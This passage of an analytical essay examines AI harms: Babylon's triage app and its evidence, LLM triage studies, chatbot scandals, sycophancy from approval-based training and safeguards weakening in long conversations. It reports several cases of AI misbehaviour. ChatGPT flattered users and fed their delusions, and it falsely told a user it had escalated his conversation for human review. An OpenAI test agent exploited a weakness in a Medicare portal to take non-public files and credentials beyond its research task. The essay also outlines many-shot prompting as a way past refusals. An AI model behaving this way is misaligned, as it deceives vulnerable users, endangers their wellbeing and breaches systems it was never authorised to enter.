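GPs also complained that GP at Hand drained money from ordinary practices. The NHS pays a practice for each registered patient, using a formula based partly on age and sex. GP at Hand attracted people with relatively few needs, while those with complex illnesses stayed with their existing practices. Ipsos MORI, which evaluated the service for the NHS, concluded that the NHS "may be overcompensating" it, according to SourceMaterial's *Health company favoured by Hancock linked to Tory donors*. Babylon replied that it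 received about 40% less per patient than the national average. Either way, the symptom checker wasn't the cause, because a perfectly accurate one would have drawn the same patients under the same formula.

The last complaint was about political favour. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, called GP at Hand "revolutionary" and praised it in a newspaper supplement that Babylon had helped to fund, according to HuffPost UK's *Matt Hancock Accused Of Breaking Ministerial Code Over Private Health Firm Endorsement*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2019) reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's top adviser, had done paid work for the company. This support may have made officials slower to challenge Babylon, but it can't explain how the app reached patients, because both routes into the NHS were open before Hancock took office.

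### What Babylon's studies measured

The NHS 111 pilot rested partly on the study by Middleton and colleagues. Actors played patients from 102 written cases, and consulted doctors and nurses before entering the same cases in the app. Three clinicians had decided by majority vote what the right advice was. The percentages in the study work out as follows:

| | Nurses | Doctors | Babylon's app |
|---|---|---|---|
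| Right level of care | 75 of 102 | 79 of 102 | 90 of 102 |
| Emergencies sent to A&E | 14 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Other cases sent to A&E | 9 | 8 | 7 |

(The study's text puts the doctors' accuracy at 75.5%, but its own table gives 77.5%, which matches 79 cases.)

The app did well, but 17 emergencies are too few to show that it was safe. An app that missed one emergency in ten would still catch all 17 about one time in six. A Babylon employee wrote the cases, though outside experts reviewed them. IE University's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* points out that the study gave little detail on its methods and that every author worked for the company.

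Unlike a frightened person at home, the actors had also studied a script and could ask a supervising clinician when unsure how to answer. Before the pilot, the NHS itself tested the app on every reported serious incident in the area and found the app's advice appropriate each time. The NHS doesn't appear to have published the details.

The claim to match doctors was based on the 2018 study, in which seven GPs and the app assessed up to 100 invented cases. The app's advice was safe in 97.0% of cases and the doctors' in 93.1%, where "safe" meant at least as urgent as an independent judge thought necessary. An app that sent everybody to A&E would score 100% on that measure. The app's advice was neither too urgent nor too relaxed in 90.0% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors.

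Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics in Sydney, criticized the study in a blog post, *Paper Review* (2018), because GPs had played the patients and some of them worked for Babylon. The cases included only conditions the model covered, which excluded skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses. One doctor performed far worse than the others and saw more cases, and without that doctor the humans beat the app on every measure of diagnosis. The study included no statistical tests. On triage, the app still leads without the weakest doctor, 97.0% to about 93.7%, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

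Coiera and two colleagues then wrote to *The Lancet* that the study offered no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. Babylon replied that it had never meant to claim superiority in natural settings and had itself called for larger studies, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). Babylon's reply was accurate about the paper but hard to reconcile with the launch event. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told Undark that the study would not have been enough for her to bring the AI into medical practice.

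Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, told the New Statesman (2018) that randomised trials gave the highest level of evidence, but that Babylon's two reports did not include one because such testing was slow. In 2019 the company was still planning its first trials, and people had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times.

### How a low-risk class let it through

Babylon's app was in class I, the lowest-risk category of medical device under British rules. Manufacturers of class I devices register them and certify their own compliance. When Margaret McCartney, a Glasgow GP, asked the regulator, the MHRA, about this in 2018, it told her that its role was purely administrative and that it did not assess or approve anything. Babylon had been describing the app as "certified as a medical device with the MHRA", and the agency said it would ask the company to stop, according to McCartney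 in *AI in medicine must be rigorously tested*.

Other bodies each checked something else. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers, examined Babylon but did not mention whether the app was reliable. The General Medical Council regulates doctors. NHS England reviewed the clinical safety of GP at Hand in 2018 and also passed the symptom checker. Pulse's *Babylon GP at Hand evaluation will not determine whether service is ‘safe’* reported that the £250,000 independent evaluation by Ipsos MORI would not include a comprehensive assessment of the symptom checker.

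Watkins finally met the MHRA in October 2020. The agency's clinical director for devices wrote to him that December, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." The director added that planned rules to tighten control of such software were no longer due to take effect, and that confidentiality prevented the agency from discussing any investigation. The public learned of the letter only when journalists obtained it three months later. Babylon responded that the MHRA had made no public statement about the app's safety and had imposed no penalty, according to Lintern (2021), in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*.

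At that point investors were reportedly valuing Babylon at up to $4 billion. In 2023 it ran out of money. It tried to sell its British business, including an NHS practice that by then had 100,000 patients, and two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy, Digital Health reported. The government later told parliament that it had no plans for an independent review of its work with Babylon, and cited the 2019 Ipsos MORI report.

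### Whether anyone was harmed

Babylon said in 2020 that no patient had reported harm. In response to a freedom of information request, the MHRA counted fewer than five reports from health professionals about symptom-checking apps. Both are weak evidence of safety. As with Epic's sepsis alarm, a patient who gets bad advice rarely knows the software was at fault, and a doctor who sees the patient later may never hear about the app.

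The test for a main cause needs a known harm, and none has been established here, but it can still be used to compare the faults. Correcting the 20 errors Watkins found left any he hadn't thought to look for. If Babylon had never claimed to match doctors, the app would have given the same advice. A requirement for independent testing on real patients would have forced somebody to measure how often the app missed emergencies before the app was widely used. If there was serious harm, the missing tests are most likely the main cause, though only if regulators would have acted on a bad result.

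There may also have been no net harm. The doctors and nurses in Babylon's first study each missed three of 17 emergencies, and the NHS 111 phone line makes mistakes too. An app that made fewer mistakes than the alternative would have prevented harm, even if some of its mistakes looked absurd on video. Only a comparison on real patients could have shown whether there was net harm.

Watkins was right about the errors, and he came close to the deeper problem of missing tests by complaining to the regulator as well as to the company. But press coverage was mostly about individual wrong answers, and Babylon could respond by fixing them. The coverage and the fixes would have been the same whether the app was good or terrible overall.

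### People using language models

Millions of people now describe their symptoms to general chatbots. These run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers. Such models do well in medical exams, which may lead people to infer, as Babylon did from its 81% score, that they can advise patients as well as doctors do.

Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, tested that inference in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom could consult one of three language models, while a control group could not. The models performed strongly on the scenarios by themselves. People who used them did no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, according to the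 summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*. Users gave the models incomplete information and got incomplete information back, and they struggled to use the models' suggestions.

A test of the model alone would have missed that failure. Babylon's studies had the same gap, because actors and GPs played the patients from scripts. Medical training doesn't necessarily prevent the failure. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Bean's participants were imagining an illness, however, and people in real pain may describe their symptoms better or worse.

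### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that in 52% of emergencies it had advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go to A&E at once. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether a relative played the symptoms down.

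The 52% comes from only four cases covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each case was run in 16 versions, giving 64 answers. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. The chatbot's answers identified the warning signs but discounted them, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It recognised all 128 versions of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

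Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argued in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the exam format had produced much of the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. The critics, who included Coiera, couldn't use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same cases to six other models.

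| How the models received and answered the four emergency cases | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write, one letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write, free answer | 50% |

The freer format appeared to do worse, but all its failures were answers advising same-day care, which the scoring counted as the 24-to-48-hour category. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to go to A&E depended on something the model asked the patient to check, and in a conversation the patient could have replied. In a separate test on one asthma case, three models chose the emergency option 0% to 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter, but always advised emergency care when they could write freely.

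The evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. On the plain versions of the 60 cases, its answers fell within the accepted range 80% of the time, but that average isn't reassuring because it doesn't show how badly the app did on asthma.

The most worrying finding did not depend on the letters. When a 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the chatbot displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it displayed the banner in none of them. OpenAI can change the model at any time, so these faults may already be gone, or others may have appeared.

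Research on real patients is still scarce. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies of triage tools in everyday general practice and found four. All four tools followed fixed rules, and none of the studies assessed adverse events. The tools' advice was not urgent enough in 2% to 17% of cases, a range that partly reflects how each study defined "not urgent enough". Meanwhile, patients in England sent GPs 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, and AI increasingly sorts such requests before a clinician sees them.

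### Device rules in 2026

Companies in Britain can still classify some of their own AI software as class I. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, a language-model tool that listens to medical consultations, as a "self-declared" class I device. In May the MHRA published draft regulations that would change how it classifies devices. They would require stronger evidence and could move some products into higher classes, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026).

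Critics told the *Health Service Journal* that the draft was "a disgrace". They said software that diagnoses a condition could face more scrutiny than software that treats one, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026). A company could then certify its own chatbot for severe mental illness, in the same class as a walking stick. If the critics are right, the draft would tighten control over apps like Babylon's but leave a similar gap for chatbots that offer therapy.

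In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) notes that on the same day the MHRA opened applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out AI devices under supervision, and that this phase will cover monitoring after release. Nobody had collected and published that kind of monitoring data on Babylon's app.

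In 2019, when Babylon was preparing to expand into the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the power to regulate symptom checkers but chose not to enforce its device rules against them because it considered them relatively low-risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues now suggest that consumer health AI may need safety checks before sale, as higher-risk medical devices do.

### Utah's staged pilot

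Utah has begun to let AI prescribe, with doctors' checks that loosen in stages. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot of an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.
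3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

Nolla's app treats only adults and does not handle severe acne. It offers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, all approved in advance. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases.

Babylon's app had no period in which a doctor checked each answer before a patient acted on it. Even with such checks, 100 patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of them suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The published stages also depend on the number of patients treated, with no stated error rate at which the checks would tighten again.

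If clinicians would disagree with 4% of prescriptions and the app treats 1,000 people in the third stage, about 40 people would get a treatment a doctor would not have chosen. A doctor who reviewed one case in ten would see about four of these cases. This is probably tolerable for an acne cream, because most mistakes will be mild and the patient can see whether the cream is working. The same schedule would be much riskier for chest pain.

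It is also unclear whether Utah's permission is enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA needed to review it before the pilot began.

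## Chatbot scandals: offensive words or training and monitoring

Patients rarely find out when a triage app gives them bad advice, but when a chatbot praises Hitler, people post screenshots within minutes and its maker soon has to explain. Most of the famous chatbot scandals were about offensive output like this. The worst reported harm came from private conversations that went on for weeks or months, and the public learned of it only when survivors and families showed the transcripts to reporters and lawyers.

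### Offensive replies: Tay, Sydney and Grok

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Within hours it was repeating racist posts and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", but in its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company admitted that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse and overlooked this one. One weakness was a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. Microsoft took the bot offline within a day.

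In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and testers soon posted conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour exchange in which the bot called itself Sydney, its internal codename, professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Many readers wondered whether it had feelings. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it tended to copy the tone of the person typing. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages, so the limit made little difference to most users. Microsoft raised it to six within days and to 30 by June.

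Microsoft had been testing versions of the bot in India since 2020, and a user had complained on its support forum in November 2022 that the bot was rude. Microsoft imposed the limit only after the press coverage, which supports the view that outrage gets results where ordinary complaints don't.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised and said that for 16 hours a code change had given Grok outdated instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI removed the instructions and promised to publish the new ones. Two months earlier, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI had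 promised a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

By their makers' accounts, Tay copied its users' words, Sydney copied their tone, and Grok copied the tone of the posts around it. The harm was mostly the offence itself, and the makers ended it quickly by removing whatever had produced the replies. But people were complaining about the content, and a company can answer that complaint by blocking certain words and topics. Such blocking will not catch a bot that goes along with a frightened or deluded person, because its replies sound kind and are harder to spot than racist ones.

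### How training on approval produces flattery

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its makers train it to give answers that people like. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they choose. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

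The formula gives two answers with equal scores a 50% chance each of being preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead a 73% chance. The makers then adjust the chatbot to make its answers score as high as possible. The formula doesn't measure truth, so if raters like being agreed with, agreement raises the score. A 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, found that preference models often favoured well-written flattery over a more accurate answer that contradicted the user.

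In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted replies that praised absurd business ideas and approved of a decision to stop taking medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In two published explanations, which Georgetown Law quotes, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

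In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether to put all their savings into a poor business plan. A small change in weighting can affect whether the chatbot answers honestly or flatters them.

| Score | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Users' ratings | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

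The honest answer scores higher until the ratings count for a third of the total. Beyond that, training pushes the model towards flattery, although only the weighting of the two signals has changed.

OpenAI also admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its other measurements looked good. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that trial users returned more often to the new version, and that managers overruled a warning from the team responsible for the chatbot's tone. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as reasons to stop a release.

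This was a good response to the complaint, but the update was not a main cause of the worst harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents later sued OpenAI, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent most of May in a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, says that a series of updates earlier in 2025 had already made the chatbot act like a friend and confidant. Users noticed the April version because its flattery was ridiculous, and the complaints died down after OpenAI went back to a version that was less obviously flattering.

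Public anger later led OpenAI to bring back a more flattering model. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Many people protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It did not remove the model from ChatGPT for good until February 2026.

### Why protections weaken in long conversations

A chatbot produces each reply by processing its maker's instructions together with the conversation so far and predicting what should come next. In a conversation hundreds of pages long, its own earlier replies are strong evidence of how the next one should sound. Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model is more likely to answer a harmful question if the preceding text contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant did so, and that the effect grows with the number of exchanges. A real conversation may have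 the same effect gradually and by accident.

Long conversations also give rare errors more chances to occur. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 1% over ten replies and 95% over 3,000. A bad reply then stays in the conversation and influences later ones.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025, on the day Raine's parents sued. It said its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. Microsoft had limited the length of Bing conversations for a similar reason two and a half years earlier.

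A study published the same day tested the chatbots with questions about suicide one at a time, so it could not have found this weakness. The Associated Press (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still harm people.

The best public evidence on long conversations is the transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed it with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT had told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that he should contact the National Security Agency. Adler ran ChatGPT's replies through safety tools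 that OpenAI had helped to build and publish. In a sample of 200 replies, the tools flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with the user. Because Adler ran the tools afterwards, the results show that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but not that it saw warnings and ignored them.

Brooks broke out of the delusion after describing his supposed discovery to Google's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false. Adler recommends encouraging people to start new chats more often, and the episode suggests this simple safeguard could help. But Brooks had changed models as well as starting a new conversation, so the episode doesn't prove that the length of the original conversation was to blame.

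### The Raine lawsuit

Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI relaxed its content safeguards in February 2025. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November, several of them over deaths.

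OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. OpenAI (2025) said publicly that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability.

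If both sides' figures are right, they show the same failure. The system flagged 377 messages and recommended help 100 times, so it had repeatedly detected that the boy was in danger. Another referral was unlikely to achieve what the previous 100 had not. The system lacked a next step, such as ending the conversation or bringing in a person.

### Who read the alarming chats

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour, it replied that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review as a serious incident. That was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot cannot do this. Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed that his messages were reaching OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

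Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described severe psychological harm. They told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked for the safety or legal team, they sent general advice about chatbots making mistakes, and his third attempt went no better. Adler accepts that support staff are not trained for people in crisis and that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages, but he told Fortune (2025) that "the human safety nets really seem not to have worked as intended".

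OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in users like him. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sent conversations in which users planned to hurt other people to human reviewers, who could contact the police, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt*. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy.

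*Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (Pulitzer Center, 2026) describes a tiny group that had to review millions of messages and could not keep up. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were also reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Privacy therefore can't fully explain why so few people were reading chats for safety.

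The scale of the task is a better explanation. OpenAI has said that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Reading one conversation per person, at five minutes each, would take about 2,800 full-time staff. That is a large staff, but Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2020.

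False alarms would add to the workload. If a detector caught 80% of those 1.35 million people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 10 million people a week, nine in ten of whom would not be suicidal. Acting on every flag would intrude on millions of people, and some of them would stop confiding in the chatbot and might have nobody else to tell. Reviewing only accounts with many flags over several weeks would be far more manageable, and by the Raines' figures it would have identified their son.

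Outsiders who report harmful replies have also struggled to reach anyone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form for complaints under EU law. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, but the fault is the same one Apple Card customers had complained about when they could not reach a human.

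### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

The Decoder reports that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters looked for these cases because the public was worried, so the number is weak evidence of how common such crises are.

Some suicides would follow conversations with ChatGPT even if it had no effect on suicide risk. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 900 million users die at that rate, about 1,500 of them die by suicide every week, and some will have mentioned their distress to the chatbot beforehand. Other users may have decided to live after talking to it, and they don't appear in any lawsuit. A transcript doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

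The but-for test is therefore hard to apply to a single death. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier actions, though there are exceptions. OpenAI's evidence that Raine had suicidal thoughts years earlier supports its defence. But a bad reply could make the difference for a vulnerable user in particular, so earlier illness doesn't show that the chatbot played no part.

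Comparing groups of users would give a firmer answer. A joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest users fared worst. This could mean that heavy use makes people lonely, that lonely people use ChatGPT more, or both. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, according to a New York Times report reposted by the MIT Media Lab. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company shelved the idea for months, until it heard how badly some users were affected.

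OpenAI could have answered part of the question itself. Before the April update, it randomly gave some users the new version and counted how often they came back. It could have used the same trial to compare how often each group's conversations showed signs of crisis or delusion. As with Babylon's app, only the company could make the most useful measurement.

### What the limits on teenagers did

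The deaths of teenagers caused far more anger than the delusions of adults. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died after months of conversations with a Character.AI bot, sued the company in October 2024. Character.AI let users talk to invented companions, many of them romantic, and was popular with teenagers. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle it along with several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

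Most of the remedies concerned users' age. In autumn 2025 Character.AI began removing open-ended chat for under-18s, starting with a two-hour daily limit that would fall to zero, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. In a safety document the following month, OpenAI (2025) said it was also building a system to predict whether users are over 18 and send those predicted to be younger to a version of ChatGPT with more protections.

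California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. For users an operator knows to be minors, it requires a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures to prevent sexually explicit content. Operators must also have and publish a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could mislead, because an operator whose bot referred one boy to a helpline 100 times would add 100 to its total. The law does not require a person to review such a case.

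The measures for teenagers have so far performed badly in tests. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing in which it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That same week, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered findings that the alerts meant to warn parents had not reached them. The alerts matter most here because they were supposed to supply the missing next step. Like safeguards for adults, they work only if a system notices the danger and someone acts on it in time.

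Even a perfect age limit would miss many of the people harmed. Brooks was 47, and the woman in Michigan Public's report, who died after confiding only in ChatGPT, was 29. Letting minors use a chatbot could be the main cause of the harm only if most of the victims were minors. That may well be true of Character.AI, given who used it. It is much less likely for ChatGPT, because most of its users are adults, and its flattery and the weakening of its safeguards in long conversations affect users of every age.

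Age limits are still defensible. Children are less able to judge a chatbot that flatters them, and a legislature can agree to protect them much faster than it can agree on how to train a model. But the parents' complaints went well beyond age. The Raines' lawsuit alleged that a chatbot validated their son's thinking and that the company did not act on its own warnings, which is close to the main cause as far as anyone can identify it. Lawmakers and companies took up the part of the complaint that was easiest to turn into a rule.

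OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact. The company has also started to give its models short safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI reports that in its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. That could mean a rise from 60% to 83%, for example, which would still leave one reply in six unsafe. But the summaries do at least address the fault, the loss of context over time, and they work for users of any age.

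### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, and warned that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable offer.

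The court papers do not clearly show that the families' lawsuits destroyed Character.AI. They cite the high cost of developing the service first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) puts more weight on the costs, reporting that the company was still losing a great deal of money after it had made the product worse for users. Losing its teenage users presumably also hurt the company.

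The product survived. On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million for the brand, the apps and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Character.AI said the new owner was committed to its safety standards. Buyers in this kind of sale usually don't take on the seller's debts or the legal claims against it, so anyone with a claim over past harm would probably have to pursue what is left of the old company.

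## AI agents on public websites in 2026: the intrusion or the late report

An AI agent acts by itself, so it can harm an organisation that has never used it, whereas a chatbot mostly harms the person talking to it. In September 2026 Australians learned that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government website three months earlier. Ministers were angry about the break-in and about how long OpenAI had taken to report it. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other.

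### Ninety-seven days

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model ran on the live internet without the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI gave it research questions and expected it to answer them from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

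The agent had trouble finding the figures, and early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. Documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that it then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, whose predecessor ran Robodebt, runs the portal. The agent found a weakness in the portal and used it to reach non-public files.

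OpenAI did not notice the Medicare break-in at the time. In July an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted OpenAI to review billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the break-in. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

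| Period in 2026 | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the break-in |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had the email, but the Prime Minister's office did not know |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The Prime Minister's office knew, but the public did not |

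OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days of the delay. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and also objected to its use of a public mailbox (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government also delayed, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

### What the agent reached

On the day, SBS News ran the headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Anyone who read only that could have thought that a machine had their medical records. The article itself quoted Albanese as saying that the portal held non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures, and that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. Five days later, The Queenslander still called it a "Medicare hack" in the headline *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack,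 creates task force* (2026).

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. In November Albanese called the direct implications "minor", though he said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

The break-in went further than OpenAI first reported. In the email of 10 September, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia, along with internal files and aggregate statistics.

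Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company waited at least four weeks and still got an important fact wrong. Kwon conceded that it is better to warn people early with partial information.

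OpenAI's agents also reached three other Australian sites, with less serious results. They got logs and settings from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, but no records of individuals. They retrieved survey totals and settings from Victoria's health department, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether those should have been accessible. The data they downloaded from the federal statistics institute appears to have been public already. Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, which had its agents' logs. By 6 October the number of government sites involved had risen to at least five.

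### The government's review

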